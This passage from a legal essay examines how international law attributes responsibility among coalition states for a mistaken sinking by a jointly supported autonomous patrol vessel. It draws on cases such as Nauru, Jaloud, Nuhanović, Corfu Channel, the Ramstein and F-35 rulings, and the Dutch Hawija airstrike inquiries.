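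Pacholska gives the example of an automated gun guarding a military base. Villagers fleeing an attack approach after dark, carrying machetes for protection, and do not heed the warnings. In one version, sentries confirm that the group looks hostile and the commander authorises the shooting. In the other, the gun fires without separate confirmation. The commander in the first version can make an honest mistake about the villagers, but in the second nobody formed a view about them, so it is unclear whose mistake a court should examine. Calling the gun a state organ does not resolve this, because someone would still have to hold the reasonable belief attributed to the organ. Pacholska concludes that the hardest problems come from old uncertainties in the law of war, not from AI, and this seems right for the patrol vessel too.

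The choice of theory also matters if A lends the vessel to B. Gaeta regards the vessel as equipment, so Article 6 does not apply to it, and B's sailors act for B when they use it. If the vessel is instead comparable to an organ of A, its acts remain attributable to A until B has exclusive direction and control. A's engineers might prevent that by keeping a remote link for updates. Treating machines as organs would therefore make it harder for A to transfer responsibility by handing over the controls. For machines that people can still configure and stop, Gaeta's position is simpler and gives D what it needs.

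Boutin's approach is more useful for identifying what the other partners did. B's officers chose which data to give A, and that choice was B's own act. But it was a different act from the shot, and whether B is responsible for that choice depends mainly on the separate rules on aid or assistance.

### Nauru and its three administrators

A state can also act on behalf of several others. In 1947 the United Nations placed Nauru, a Pacific island rich in phosphate, under the joint administration of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Australia ran the island for all three. By the time Nauru became independent in 1968, mining had ruined much of the land. In 1989 Nauru sued Australia alone at the International Court of Justice for failing to restore the areas mined before July 1967.

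Australia objected that it had administered Nauru jointly with two other governments, so the court could not judge it without also judging them in their absence. In 1992 the court rejected this objection by nine votes to four. The joint "Administering Authority" had no legal personality separate from the three governments, and Australia had played a special role in running the island. A ruling against Australia might well affect the legal position of the other two, but the court did not have to decide their responsibility first.

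The court left open whether Australia would owe full compensation or only a share, and the parties settled in 1993 before it decided. Without admitting responsibility, Australia agreed to pay A$107 million, with A$57 million as a cash settlement and the rest over twenty years. New Zealand and the United Kingdom later contributed A$12 million each, so Australia bore A$83 million, more than three quarters of the total. The contributions did not match the partners' shares of the phosphate, which a 1919 agreement had set at 42% each for Britain and Australia and 16% for New Zealand.

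Under *Nauru*, A cannot block D's claim merely by pointing out that B and C took part. The case gives weaker support to a claim against B or C, because Australia was exercising powers that a treaty had given to three governments jointly, whereas A's vessel belongs to A's navy. D's claim against B or C would be stronger if the partners had set up a joint body to make the decisions. In 2007 an arbitral tribunal treated the commission that supervises the Channel Tunnel as a joint organ of Britain and France, so both could be held responsible for its failures.

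### Coalition members in court

The European Court of Human Rights has decided most of the cases on joint military operations. Its rulings do not transfer perfectly to a claim by D, because the Court applies the European Convention on Human Rights, which also requires a victim to fall within a state's jurisdiction. They are still the best evidence of how judges approach such operations.

Saddam Hussein's case against 21 European members of the coalition in Iraq also shows how little membership proves. It failed in 2006, partly for lack of evidence about what each state had done. American forces had captured him, and the United States, which commanded the coalition, is not a party to the Convention. The court held that belonging to a coalition with the United States was not enough to bring him within the 21 states' jurisdiction. C could make much the same argument if D's only complaint was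 that C's flag appeared on the patrol's documents.

In *Behrami and Saramati* (2007), the court went further and protected states whose own soldiers had been involved. Children in Kosovo had found unexploded bomblets from NATO's 1999 air campaign, and one went off, killing a boy and badly injuring his brother. Their father blamed the French troops in charge of the area for not clearing or marking the site. Saramati complained that the NATO-led force had detained him on the orders of its commanders, first a Norwegian officer and later a French one.

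The court held that clearing the bomblets was the responsibility of the United Nations mission in Kosovo. It also attributed Saramati's detention to the United Nations, because the Security Council had kept "ultimate authority and control" over the force and had delegated only operational command. As a result, neither complaint could proceed against the states. In its commentary on the 2011 articles, the Commission is sceptical of this reasoning, since a body with ultimate control may have had no role in the act at issue. Here, the Security Council did not decide whether to detain Saramati.

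The court reached the opposite result in *Al-Jedda* (2011). British forces had interned a man in Basra for more than three years without charge, and Britain argued that the United Nations was responsible because the Security Council had authorised the multinational force. The court found that the Security Council had neither effective control nor ultimate authority and control over the troops' conduct, so it attributed the internment to Britain without choosing between the two tests.

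A state cannot easily pass responsibility for its soldiers' acts to the ally in command either. In 2004 a Dutch officer fired at a car that had driven through a checkpoint in south-eastern Iraq, and a passenger, Azhar Jaloud, died. The Netherlands pointed out that a British officer commanded the multinational division there. The European Court of Human Rights held in *Jaloud* (2014) that carrying out another state's orders does not by itself relieve a state of its obligations. It found that the Netherlands had kept full command over its troops and that they were not under Britain's exclusive direction and control.

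The Dutch courts also held that two bodies can be responsible for the same conduct. Hasan Nuhanović worked as an interpreter for the United Nations at Srebrenica, where a Dutch battalion served as peacekeepers. On 13 July 1995 the battalion made his father and brother leave its compound, and Bosnian Serb forces killed them. In 2013 the Dutch Supreme Court attributed the men's removal to the Netherlands under the effective control test, because the Dutch government had been closely involved in the evacuation after the town fell.

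The Supreme Court looked at who had factual control over the particular conduct, in all the circumstances. It did not require proof that the Dutch government had overridden a United Nations order. It also accepted that the same conduct might be attributable to the United Nations, so it did not need to decide that question. In a later case about other victims, the Dutch courts found that the Netherlands had effective control from 11 p.m. on 11 July 1995, when different people began making the decisions, although the battalion's formal position had not changed.

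### The patrol vessel under three commands

In the simplest arrangement, A is in command. A's officers set the patrol area and the conditions for opening fire, so the sinking is A's act even if the vessel did not follow its settings. B supplied data, and C supplied a port and a radar feed, but this does not make the sinking their act. That could change if the partners ran a joint control room where every attack needed approval from an officer of each state. Each approval would be an act of the officer's own government, and D could argue that the control room was a joint organ of all three. That argument would be much weaker if B and C only had a right to be consulted.

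Suppose instead that B takes remote control, as AUKUS partners have practised with each other's vessels. If B's sailors assign the area and release the weapon, the attack is B's act under Article 4. D does not need to rely on Article 6, because B's sailors never stopped working for B. A may still be responsible for failing to act if its engineers could have stopped the vessel, but D would have to show that A had a duty to stop it.

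The result is less clear if B's sailors are following instructions from A's admiral. B could argue that it had lent its sailors to A, but *Jaloud* suggests that this argument succeeds only if A had exclusive direction and control over them. The admiral's order would be A's act in any case. Both states could then be responsible for connected but separate conduct.

An autonomous vessel raises a difficulty that the Dutch checkpoint did not. Suppose A's staff enter the conditions for opening fire at noon, B takes over at 12:10, and the vessel sinks the boat at 12:15, without either state having chosen the target. B is more plausibly the user, because it accepted the vessel with those settings and could have changed them or stopped the patrol. If the software let B steer but locked the firing conditions, A would still control the most important function. No international court has decided a case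 like this, so the partners should expect a dispute over which functions B actually received.

When an alliance headquarters gives the orders, attribution depends partly on whether the headquarters has its own legal personality. A staff that A, B and C have set up among themselves probably has none, like the authority that administered Nauru, and its officers still act for their own states. NATO does have legal personality, so the 2011 articles could apply to it. D would then have to find out whether NATO or A had effective control over the attack.

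If a headquarters officer approved the attack on the fishing boat, the case for attributing it to the organisation is strong. If headquarters only assigned a stretch of sea, and A's officers set the confidence threshold at which the vessel would fire, A probably kept effective control. Under *Behrami*, the attack might still be attributed to whoever had ultimate authority, but the later cases and the Commission's commentary make that a poor argument for A to rely on. If A's defence ministry was directing the operation alongside headquarters, *Nuhanović* supports attributing the attack to both A and the organisation.

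A has a practical reason to emphasise the role of headquarters. The International Court hears contentious cases only between states, so D could not sue NATO there, and international organisations often have immunity in national courts. Relatives of people killed at Srebrenica lost their claim against the United Nations because of its immunity. A claim against the member states may also end before a court considers attribution. Yugoslavia sued ten NATO members over the 1999 bombing, and the International Court ended all ten cases on jurisdictional grounds.

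### What governments have agreed on accountability

Governments have agreed on several general statements about accountability for autonomous weapons, but not on how partners should divide it. The main talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records that the treaty's group of governmental experts agreed in 2022 that a state is responsible for every internationally wrongful act of its own involving such weapons. This does little to help D, because it applies only once an act is known to be the state's, which is what D has to prove.

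The group's more detailed draft of December 2025, the *Rolling text* (2025), provided that responsibility and accountability cannot pass to machines. States would have to ensure individual accountability through a human chain of command, have effective internal procedures for investigating incidents, and take all appropriate steps to prevent and suppress violations by people, or on territory, under their jurisdiction. C might have to consider that last requirement before offering its port.

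The draft recommends that states review any modification that significantly affects how a weapon identifies and engages targets, which would cover A's retraining of the vessel's recognition model. It also recommends that states ensure a weapon cannot significantly modify its mission parameters, including through real-time machine learning, without human intervention. A state that followed this advice would not field the kind of machine that Pacholska proposes to treat as an organ.

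The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. It describes lethal autonomous weapon systems as weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and lethally engage a target without an operator's intervention. Earlier drafts had required the components to be functionally integrated. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the lawyer Aurel Sari reads that requirement as excluding a military weather station whose data a missile battery can do without. The new, looser wording might include a sensor merely because it can feed information into an attack.

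C's radar could therefore count as part of A's weapon, and C might have to review the radar's legality even though a radar is not itself a weapon. Sari notes that it is unclear whether governments intended this. Even if the radar did count, the sinking would not become C's act, because whether the radar is part of the weapon is a separate question from who used the weapon.

In the final negotiations, one delegation supported the report's principle that accountability cannot pass to machines and its requirement of a human chain of command, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. But the report is not a treaty. Another United Nations transcript records that Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that the agreed elements create no new legal obligations, and that provisions using "must" apply to each state only to the extent of its existing obligations. Turkey is not a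 party to Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that contains many of the rules on targeting, so two coalition partners could accept the same text but have different obligations under it.

The treaty's review conference in November 2026 produced no binding rules. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that it ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. Around 100 countries backed the move, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding measures, according to The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). Because the conference works by consensus, any country can block a decision.

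Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that a clear majority had supported negotiating a legally binding protocol. At about two in the morning on the last day of the conference, the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that would include prohibitions and restrictions. Russia objected, and by half past three "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate" and the prohibitions removed. Løvold writes for an advocacy group that wants a treaty, but ABC News also reports that the conference softened the text and made no commitment to binding rules.

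In February 2026, at a summit in A Coruña, Spain, in the REAIM series on responsible military AI, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed a non-binding declaration affirming human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and encouraging clear chains of command. Britain signed, but the United States and China declined. Two of the three AUKUS partners have therefore taken different positions on a text about machines they are developing together, although the rules of attribution apply to both whether or not they signed.

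## When a state answers for a partner's machine

Even if the sinking is A's act alone, D may have a claim against B and C, but only if helping or failing to restrain A was itself a wrong.

D needs such a claim if A refuses to pay or does not accept any court's jurisdiction. Whether B and C are responsible depends largely on what they knew about the vessel, and they have some choice over how much they find out.

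### Aid or assistance

Under Article 16 of the 2001 articles, a state that aids or assists another state's wrongful act is responsible if it knows the circumstances of the act and the act would also be wrongful if the helper committed it. The International Court of Justice accepted in 2007 that this rule reflects customary law, which binds states without a treaty. The helper is responsible only for its help, so C would be responsible for lending the port and the radar, while A would remain responsible for the eight deaths.

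Many forms of help can count. *Guiding Principles on Shared Responsibility in International Law* (Nollkaemper, d'Aspremont and colleagues, 2020) lists military equipment, bases, refuelling and information used for targeting, among others. According to the International Law Commission's commentary, the help must contribute significantly to the wrongful act but need not be essential to it. C's radar feed would probably qualify if the vessel used it to find the fishing boat, but not if the vessel relied on its own camera. The port is a harder case because, although the vessel had to refuel somewhere, the port has no closer connection to this shot than to all the patrols on which nothing happened.

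A state is not responsible for assisting a lawful act. In 1986 American aircraft flew from British bases to bomb Tripoli and Benghazi. Libya accused Britain of wrongdoing, and Britain replied that it had assisted the United States in lawful self-defence. Similarly, if a court excuses A's shot as an honest and reasonable mistake, D has no claim against B or C under Article 16.

Article 17 makes a state that directs and controls another state's wrongful act responsible for the act itself. D would therefore prefer it to Article 16, but the standard is much higher. The Commission's commentary describes control as domination over the wrongful conduct, rather than mere oversight or influence, and direction as operative instructions rather than suggestions. Neither B's advice on labelling images nor C's conditions for using its port would meet this standard.

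### What a partner has to know

Article 16 refers only to knowledge, but the Commission's commentary adds that the helper must intend to facilitate the wrongful conduct. On that reading B would almost never be responsible, because it gave A the data to help the vessel recognise warships and did not intend to help sink fishing boats. Nollkaemper and colleagues reject the intent requirement because intent may be impossible to prove when states cooperate in secret. They also lower the standard of knowledge to cover a state that "should have known" the circumstances.

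Support for this lower standard is mixed. The Netherlands proposed it while the Commission was drafting the 2001 articles, but the final text still uses the word "knowledge". Nollkaemper and colleagues also cite the *Corfu Channel* case (1949), in which mines in Albanian waters damaged two British warships. The International Court inferred that Albania must have known about the mines, partly because it kept a close watch on the channel. Because the Court found that Albania did know, the case supports proving knowledge by circumstantial evidence more than it supports liability for ignorance. In another of their examples, residents argued that two development banks knew or should have known that a dam in Guatemala would violate their rights, but the Inter-American Court ruled only on Guatemala's own acts.

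Human rights cases offer better support. In *El-Masri* (2012), the European Court of Human Rights held Macedonia responsible for handing a man to American agents when it knew or ought to have known that he faced a real risk of ill-treatment. But that case concerned Macedonia's own duty to a person in its custody. Boutin helped draft the 2020 Principles but, in a later article, still describes Article 16 as requiring actual knowledge. D would be wise to plead that B and C knew, and keep "should have known" as a fallback.

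Proving knowledge is particularly difficult when a model's faults show up only as a pattern. Suppose A's tests put the chance of mistaking a fishing boat for a warship at 1 in 10,000, and the patrol meets 200 fishing boats a month. If the tests were right, the chance of at least one false alarm in the first month would be about 2%, so a single error might be bad luck. The chance of three or more false alarms in three months would be about 1 in 29,000. Anyone who had seen reports of all three would have good reason to think the tests were wrong.

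A single partner may not know about all three false alarms, however. If A recorded one, B's analysts another and C's radar operators the third, each state would know of only one mistake, which might be bad luck. Together they would have enough evidence to stop the vessel, but D could not easily show that any of them had actual knowledge of the fault.

Boutin gives two examples of how a partner might acquire that knowledge. In one, a state uses AI to supply a partner with possible targets that need further checks, and the partner attacks without adequate human approval. The supplier becomes responsible if it learns of this, for instance from repeated targeting mistakes, and continues its support. In the other, a state repeatedly deploys a system with biased output, and its coalition partners let this continue after they learn of the problem. In both cases the early victims may have a claim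 only against the state that used the system, because its partners did not yet know.

Bias can be harder to detect than a run of mistakes. Suppose the vessel wrongly flags 6 of the 300 boats it meets from D and 3 of the 900 from elsewhere. Boats from D are six times as likely to be wrongly flagged. A partner that receives only the nine alarms cannot work this out, because it doesn't know how many boats the vessel correctly ignored. It might assume that the patrol sails near D and that this is why most of the alarms concern D's boats.

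A partner that knows of such a pattern knows that A is using a weapon that repeatedly mistakes civilians for targets. It should not matter that the partner cannot predict which boat the vessel will attack next. The same evidence makes it harder for A to call the next mistake reasonable, which helps D show that there was a wrongful act to assist.

Responsibility also depends on when a state learns of the problem. If B learned of the false alarms three months after handing over its data, the original transfer would not count as knowing assistance, but sending another batch might. C supplies its radar feed continuously, so it could become responsible by leaving the feed on after its operators reported the problem.

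### Ensuring respect for the law of war

Under Common Article 1 of the 1949 Geneva Conventions, states undertake "to respect and to ensure respect" for the conventions. The International Committee of the Red Cross reads this as requiring a state not to assist its partners' violations and to do what it reasonably can to prevent or end them. Boutin takes a similar view and considers constructive knowledge sufficient here, so a state can be responsible for what it should have known.

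The United States disputes that the article creates a general duty to make other states comply. The narrower duty not to encourage violations is better established, since the International Court of Justice applied it to American support for the contras in *Nicaragua*. In April 2024, in Nicaragua's case against Germany, the court also reminded all states of their obligations when transferring arms to parties to an armed conflict.

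If the wider reading is right, B and C could breach Common Article 1 by doing nothing. Their obligations depend on their influence over A. B could refuse to supply more data until A retested the model, and C could suspend the radar feed or close the port. To obtain compensation for the eight deaths, D would still have to connect those deaths to B's or C's failure to act. That would be difficult if A could easily have used another port.

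Common Article 1 may not help D if the patrol took place in peacetime. D could then turn to another rule from *Corfu Channel*, under which a state must not knowingly allow others to use its territory for acts contrary to the rights of other states. This rule would cover C's port, but D would again have to prove knowledge.

Boutin argues that a state's duty to check military AI before acquiring it includes seeking information from the supplier, and that wilful blindness is no excuse. This duty applies most directly to A, which put B's data into a weapon. It is less clear that B had to investigate what A later did with the data.

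### Ramstein and the F-35 parts

In 2025, German and Dutch courts ruled on their governments' support for another state's military operations, in which neither government had used force itself. Neither case depended on the use of an autonomous weapon, but Germany's position resembles C's, and the Dutch case shows how export rules can restrict a supplier.

The US air base at Ramstein, in Germany, helps relay signals to American drones. ECCHR's *No responsibility, no consequences* states that the United States could not control its drones over Yemen in real time without the data that passes through the base. In 2012 a drone strike on the Yemeni village of Khashamer killed two members of the bin Ali Jaber family. Their relatives sued the German government in 2014 to make it stop the use of Ramstein for unlawful strikes. An appeal court in Münster partly agreed with them in 2019, but the Federal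 Administrative Court overturned its ruling in 2020.

The Federal Constitutional Court dismissed the family's complaint on 15 July 2025, but it accepted that Germany can owe a concrete duty to protect foreigners abroad if there is a "sufficient connection" to the German state, according to Associated Press' *Top German court rejects case over U.S. drone strikes in Yemen* (2025). The duty also requires a serious risk of systematic violations of international law. The court left open whether Germany had such a responsibility for the drone operations, because the lower courts' findings indicated no such risk, according to osna.fm's *Germany Dismisses Key Drone Surveillance Legal Challenge* (2025).

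The family relied on the right to life in Germany's constitution (JURIST, *Germany top court dismisses case challenging US use of air base*, 2025), so the ruling does not settle how Article 16 applies to a host state. Jones (2025), in *Court rejects German responsibility in Yemen drone case*, nevertheless describes it as a finding that Germany did not violate international law. If C had a similar constitution, one mistaken sinking probably would not trigger the duty, because one mistake is not a systematic violation. Repeated sinkings might, even if C's radar feed had been accurate every time.

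The Dutch case concerned parts for the F-35 fighter jet. The Netherlands hosts one of three international hubs that store parts supplied by the United States, according to NJB's *Dutch storage and supply of F-35 fighter jet parts*. The Dutch organisations Oxfam Novib, PAX and The Rights Forum challenged the licence that allowed exports to Israel during the war in Gaza. Prakken d'Oliveira's *Supreme Court orders Minister to properly assess export of F-35 parts* (2025) reports that in February 2024 the Court of Appeal in The Hague ordered these exports to stop because it found a clear risk that Israel would use its F-35s to commit serious violations of the law of war.

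On 3 October 2025 the Supreme Court overturned that judgment, against the advice of its procurator general. It held that the Court of Appeal was not entitled to assess the risk itself (Supreme Court of the Netherlands, 2025). The Supreme Court gave the minister six weeks to reassess the licence, and the exports remained barred in the meantime. PAX's *Crucial victory* reports that the government kept the ban after the reassessment.

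The Dutch government argued that a ban would be meaningless because the United States would deliver the parts anyway (WorldECR 2025). The Supreme Court still required the minister to assess the risk. Thompson rejects the same argument when officials use it as an excuse.

The ruling is less strict about when a government must reassess an existing licence. According to *De Hoge Raad over de F-35-uitvoer naar Israël*, the court found that neither the Arms Trade Treaty nor the European Union's common rules on arms exports require this when circumstances change. But a government that chooses to reassess must apply the international criteria. Verfassungsblog's *A Judicial Compromise* (2025) criticises the court for focusing on the wording of these rules and paying much less attention to their purpose. The lack of a duty to reassess could be a serious gap for AI, because a partner might retrain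 a model many times under a licence granted for the first version.

In a later case, the Court of Appeal in The Hague found a serious risk that Israel was committing genocide in Gaza. But it left the choice of measures mainly to the Dutch government and refused to revoke existing export licences, according to *Dutch court*, an account by SOMO, one of the claimants.

Export rules can be stricter than Article 16 because a clear risk of future violations is enough to stop a transfer, without proof that a particular attack was unlawful. Boutin writes that the Arms Trade Treaty arguably covers AI for weapons, since it applies to parts and components as well as complete weapons. A finished recognition model might count as a component. Raw images like B's are harder to classify that way, although A could use them to build much the same model.

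### Acting in concert

Suppose D can prove that the three states planned the patrol together, but not that the radar feed or the dataset made a significant contribution to the sinking. Principle 7 of the 2020 Guiding Principles would make its case easier. States act in concert if each takes part in a course of conduct "with a view to achieving agreed goals". If one of them commits a wrongful act, the others share responsibility when all of the following apply:

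- they knew or should have known the circumstances of the act;
- the act would have been wrongful for them too;
- their own conduct contributed to an injury that nobody can divide between the states.

The shared goal need not be unlawful, so stopping smugglers would be enough. The deaths of eight people in one attack are an injury that cannot sensibly be divided among the partners.

This is the rule for states that comes closest to partnership liability. Nollkaemper and colleagues argue that a victim should not have to prove which part of the damage each state caused, and that states acting together can do harm that none could do alone. A state that aids another is responsible only if its aid reaches a certain threshold, but concerted action has no such threshold. Nollkaemper and colleagues suggest that the 2003 invasion of Iraq may have been concerted action even though some members' contributions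 would not count as aid. But as partners, Y and Z can be liable for X's ordinary business even if they had no way of knowing what X was doing, whereas states B and C would be responsible only if they should have known.

Principle 7 goes beyond existing law. Neither the 2001 nor the 2011 articles contain such a rule, and Nollkaemper and colleagues acknowledge that international rulings on concerted action are rare. They rely partly on a report to the Commission by James Crawford, who oversaw the final drafting of the 2001 articles. Crawford observed that when two people cause a loss in a "common adventure", the victim can usually recover all of it from either. An earlier version, *Guiding Principles on Shared Responsibility in International Law* (2019), stated that the Principles "substantiate, supplement, and adjust" existing rules. The published version calls them interpretive, but Principle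 7 is still not binding, because academics wrote it and a court could use it only as persuasive scholarship.

Chimni (2020), in *The articles on state responsibility and the guiding principles of shared responsibility*, objects that the drafters built on the 2001 articles without challenging their faults. Chimni writes from within third-world approaches to international law, a school that examines how the law disadvantages poorer countries. The Principles do not address responsibility that states share with corporations and make no allowance for weak states. If a company had trained A's model, B might have to pay for the sinking while the Principles imposed nothing on the company. If C were a poor country that rented out its port, it could owe D as much as A did.

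*On the Benefit of Reinventing the Wheel* (2020) criticises Principle 3, which covers a "single internationally wrongful act" by several states. It argues that the established rules are simpler because they treat attribution and breach separately. It also objects to making injury part of the definition of shared responsibility, since the existing articles use injury only for reparation and countermeasures. The criticism is a good one for a joint control room, where D could show attribution and breach for each state without the new concept. It is weaker against Principle 7, because the established rules offer no equivalent way to hold C responsible.

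### Full reparation and recourse

If B or C is responsible, D will want to know whether it can recover its whole loss from one of them. When several states are responsible for the same wrongful act, Article 47 of the 2001 articles lets the injured state hold each of them responsible, but it cannot recover more than it lost. The article also preserves any right of recourse between the responsible states. In its commentary, the Commission warns against assuming this equals joint and several liability in domestic law. Article 47 also fits B and C poorly, because their assistance is a separate wrong from A's attack.

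Courts have differed on whether a state owes full compensation for harm that others helped cause. In *Corfu Channel*, Albania had to compensate Britain in full, though the court did not find that Albania had laid the mines. In a 2022 judgment between the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda, the International Court said that one state may sometimes owe full reparation for harm with several causes, but that in other situations a court should divide the reparation. Dutch courts disagreed about the deaths of some 350 men whom Dutch peacekeepers had not allowed to stay in the compound at Srebrenica. A district court held the Netherlands fully responsible, the Court of Appeal reduced its share to 30%, and the Supreme Court cut it to 10%, its estimate of the men's chance of escaping the Bosnian Serb forces had they stayed. Nollkaemper and colleagues point out that this method comes from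 Dutch law and has no equivalent in international law.

Under Principle 10, each responsible state owes full reparation unless its contribution was negligible. Minor logistical support for a major operation might be negligible, though the state could still owe a small share. C would argue that its port was support of this kind. That argument would be much weaker for the radar feed if the feed had guided the vessel to the fishing boat.

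Under Principle 12, a state that has paid in full has a right of recourse against the others, but it has to prove what they owe. If C paid D 20 million, C would need evidence of A's fault, most of which would be in A's logs. C might also find no court with jurisdiction over its claim against A. The partners would do better to agree before the patrol begins on their shares, access to records and a way of settling disputes.

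### When the main wrongdoer is absent

D may be unable to bring B or C before the International Court because of a rule from the *Monetary Gold* case (1954). The case concerned gold that German forces had taken from Rome in 1943. Britain wanted the gold as part payment of the compensation Albania owed it from the *Corfu Channel* case. Italy claimed it because Albania had nationalised a bank in which Italy had an interest. To decide Italy's claim, the court would first have had to rule on whether Albania had wronged Italy. It declined to decide the claim because Albania was not a party to the case.

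In 1995 the court applied the same rule to Portugal's claim against Australia over Australia's treaty with Indonesia about the waters off East Timor. The court could not judge Australia without first judging Indonesia, which was not a party to the case.

D can sue A alone, as Nauru sued Australia. But B cannot have assisted a wrongful act unless A committed one, so a claim against B alone requires a ruling on A's conduct. If A has not accepted the court's jurisdiction, the court probably cannot hear claims against its partners either. D could try to base the claim on B's or C's breach of its own duty, such as a duty to respond to a known danger, but the court might still find that it had to judge A first.

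National courts do not face the same obstacle. The German and Dutch courts considered the risk of violations by the United States and Israel, although neither state was a party to the proceedings. But both cases concerned what a government had to do in future, and neither court awarded compensation to the victims.

### The rule for joint space launches

States have accepted much stricter liability for space objects. Under the 1972 Space Liability Convention, a launching state is liable for damage its space object causes on the ground, even if it was not at fault. States that launch an object together are jointly and severally liable. A state that provides the territory or facility for a launch counts as a participant, even if another state owns the rocket.

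The state that pays can seek reimbursement from the other participants, who may agree on their shares in advance. If two states' space objects collide and injure a third state, a separate provision divides the cost according to fault, or equally if nobody can establish how far each was at fault.

Under a similar treaty for armed autonomous vessels, C would be liable for the whole loss because it provided the port, even if it knew nothing about the vessel's faults. B would probably owe nothing, although its data might have caused the mistake. For a rocket it makes sense to single out the state that provides the launch site, but a treaty on AI would also have to cover whoever trained the model.

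The Space Liability Convention has rarely been tested. After a Soviet nuclear-powered satellite scattered debris over Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about C$6 million and settled for C$3 million. The Soviet Union had launched the satellite alone, so the case did not test the rule on joint launches. Boutin notes that strict liability for military AI would require new rules. Governments that could not agree in November 2026 to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons are unlikely to adopt such rules soon.

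### B's data and C's port

Suppose B's images included very few of D's wooden fishing boats. B did not notice, although a count would have revealed it. On earlier patrols, C's radar operators twice saw the vessel aim at fishing boats. They reported this to their navy, which left the radar feed on. The feed then led the vessel to the boat it sank. Assume also that A's attack was unlawful.

| Test | B | C |
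|---|---|---|
| Aid or assistance, actual knowledge | Probably not responsible: it did not know of the gap | Probably responsible: it knew of the earlier incidents and kept helping |
| Aid or assistance, "should have known" | Possibly responsible, if it should also have foreseen that A would rely on the data without adequate tests | Probably responsible |
| Direction and control | Not responsible | Not responsible |
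| Common Article 1, on the wider reading and if the law of war applies | Possibly in breach, if it should have known of the danger and could have influenced A | Probably in breach: it could have warned A or suspended the feed |
| Concerted action under Principle 7 | Possibly responsible, on the same question of foresight | Probably responsible |
| A treaty modelled on the space convention | Probably not liable | Liable for the whole loss |

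If B had counted the boats and warned A about the gap, the warning would prove that B knew the data was flawed, but B could reasonably have expected A to correct the problem before using the model. If B sent more data after learning that A had ignored the warning, D would have a much stronger claim under Article 16.

Under the actual-knowledge test, C would have been less exposed to liability if its operators had reported nothing, as long as it had not deliberately avoided the evidence. The test therefore gives supporting partners a reason not to monitor the systems they help. A "should have known" standard reduces that incentive, but it could also make a partner liable for faults it had the data to find but lacked the expertise to recognise.

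## How coalitions have settled real mistakes

Coalition forces have bombed the wrong people and shot down each other's aircraft, mostly through human decisions. Governments have seldom settled these cases by applying the rules on attribution and assistance. Usually the state whose forces fired has decided for itself whether to apologise and what to pay, and the partner that supplied the information has paid little or nothing.

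### Hawija

On the night of 2 June 2015, two Dutch F-16s bombed a factory in Hawija, Iraq, where Islamic State made car bombs. The explosives inside went off and wrecked the surrounding district. The Dutch government says at least 70 civilians died. The Nuhanovic Foundation's *Victims of Hawija bombing vs State of The Netherlands* gives a figure of at least 85, though the foundation supports the victims' lawsuit.

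The jets flew for a coalition under American operational leadership, and no part of the attack was autonomous. Allied staff developed the target, pilots released the bombs, and a Dutch officer held the "red card", the power to refuse a particular mission on behalf of the Netherlands.

A commission under Winnie Sorgdrager, a former justice minister, reported on the attack in January 2025. According to Just Security's *The Netherlands Apologizes for Involvement in Hawija Airstrike* (2025), the commission found that the Dutch had no intelligence of their own, no means of verifying what the Americans told them and no military lawyer to advise the red-card holder. The United States and its partners in the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, chose the targets and passed them to other coalition members, which did not see all the intelligence even afterwards. The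 Dutch armed forces had foreseen this problem in late 2014 and written doctrine for it, but had changed nothing in practice. The Nuhanovic Foundation adds that, contrary to earlier government statements, nobody had run simulations or asked experts about the risk of a secondary explosion. The red card was therefore of little use, because its holder could not tell which missions to refuse.

The Netherlands kept its part in the attack secret until journalists revealed it in 2019, so for four years the survivors did not know which coalition member had bombed them.

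The information got lost in the first reports from the base. Within hours, the Dutch detachment commander telephoned the ministry to say that civilians might have died. But in his written report he answered "no" when asked whether he suspected civilian casualties, because he had seen no hard evidence. The Sorgdrager commission thought he should have reported his suspicion. A later inquiry cleared him because he had filled in the form as everyone else did. *Bestrijding internationaal terrorisme* (2026), a letter to parliament from the Dutch Ministry of Defence, reports that only one of more than 500 such forms recorded a suspicion of civilian casualties. Because people answered "no" unless they had hard evidence, the form was a poor way to find out whether civilians had died.

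The commission also lacked a video that a Dutch F-16 had taken of the area the morning after the attack. The ministry had told it that later recordings had overwritten the video, but it turned up in March 2025, two months after the commission had reported. A second commission, under Harm Brouwer, found that copies had been in the archives of two Dutch air bases throughout. It found no sign that anyone had hidden them on purpose, and it blamed misunderstandings, staff changes and poor organisation. It also thought the video had been of limited operational use, because American drones had taken better pictures.

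The discovery had also led the Sorgdrager commission to reopen its own inquiry in May 2025. In an addendum of January 2026, it found that on 9 June 2015, six days after the attack, the defence minister and senior officials had watched a compilation that included clips from the film. It concluded that they must have realised how unlikely it was that no civilians had died, and that the ministry's conduct had obstructed parliament's oversight to an unacceptable degree.

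### Responsible but not liable

The Dutch government apologised in March 2025, and the then defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, repeated the apology in Hawija in January 2026. The Netherlands has paid nearly €4.5 million for two local projects and promised about €10 million for more, but it has paid nothing to individual victims.

In May 2026 the Dutch Ministry of Defence gave parliament its reasons. It considers the attack lawful, and holds that a state is "responsible" but not liable for the consequences of a lawful act of war. The ministry uses "responsible" more loosely than the International Law Commission, which holds a state responsible only for a wrongful act. The ministry also argued that payments would lead victims of future lawful attacks to expect the same. After ten years, it added, it would be almost impossible to establish who had suffered what damage and to exclude Islamic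 State sympathisers.

Many members of parliament were unconvinced. In the debate of 25 June, recorded in the Tweede Kamer's *Addendum op het rapport van de Commissie van onderzoek wapeninzet Hawija*, Sarah Dobbe pointed out that many victims no longer live in Hawija, so projects there do not help them. Five days later parliament passed a motion asking the government to look into limited payments in well-documented cases. The Dutch Ministry of Defence declined in a letter of 13 July, adding that it would be unfair to pay only the victims who had good documents. Piri, Belhirch and colleagues (2026), MPs from seven parties, asked in reply how hard it could be to establish that one man's five dead children had not been Islamic State sympathisers. They also asked whether the letter contained any argument new to parliament. Yeşilgöz-Zegerius (2026), the current defence minister, answered that members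 could decide which arguments to weigh when they voted.

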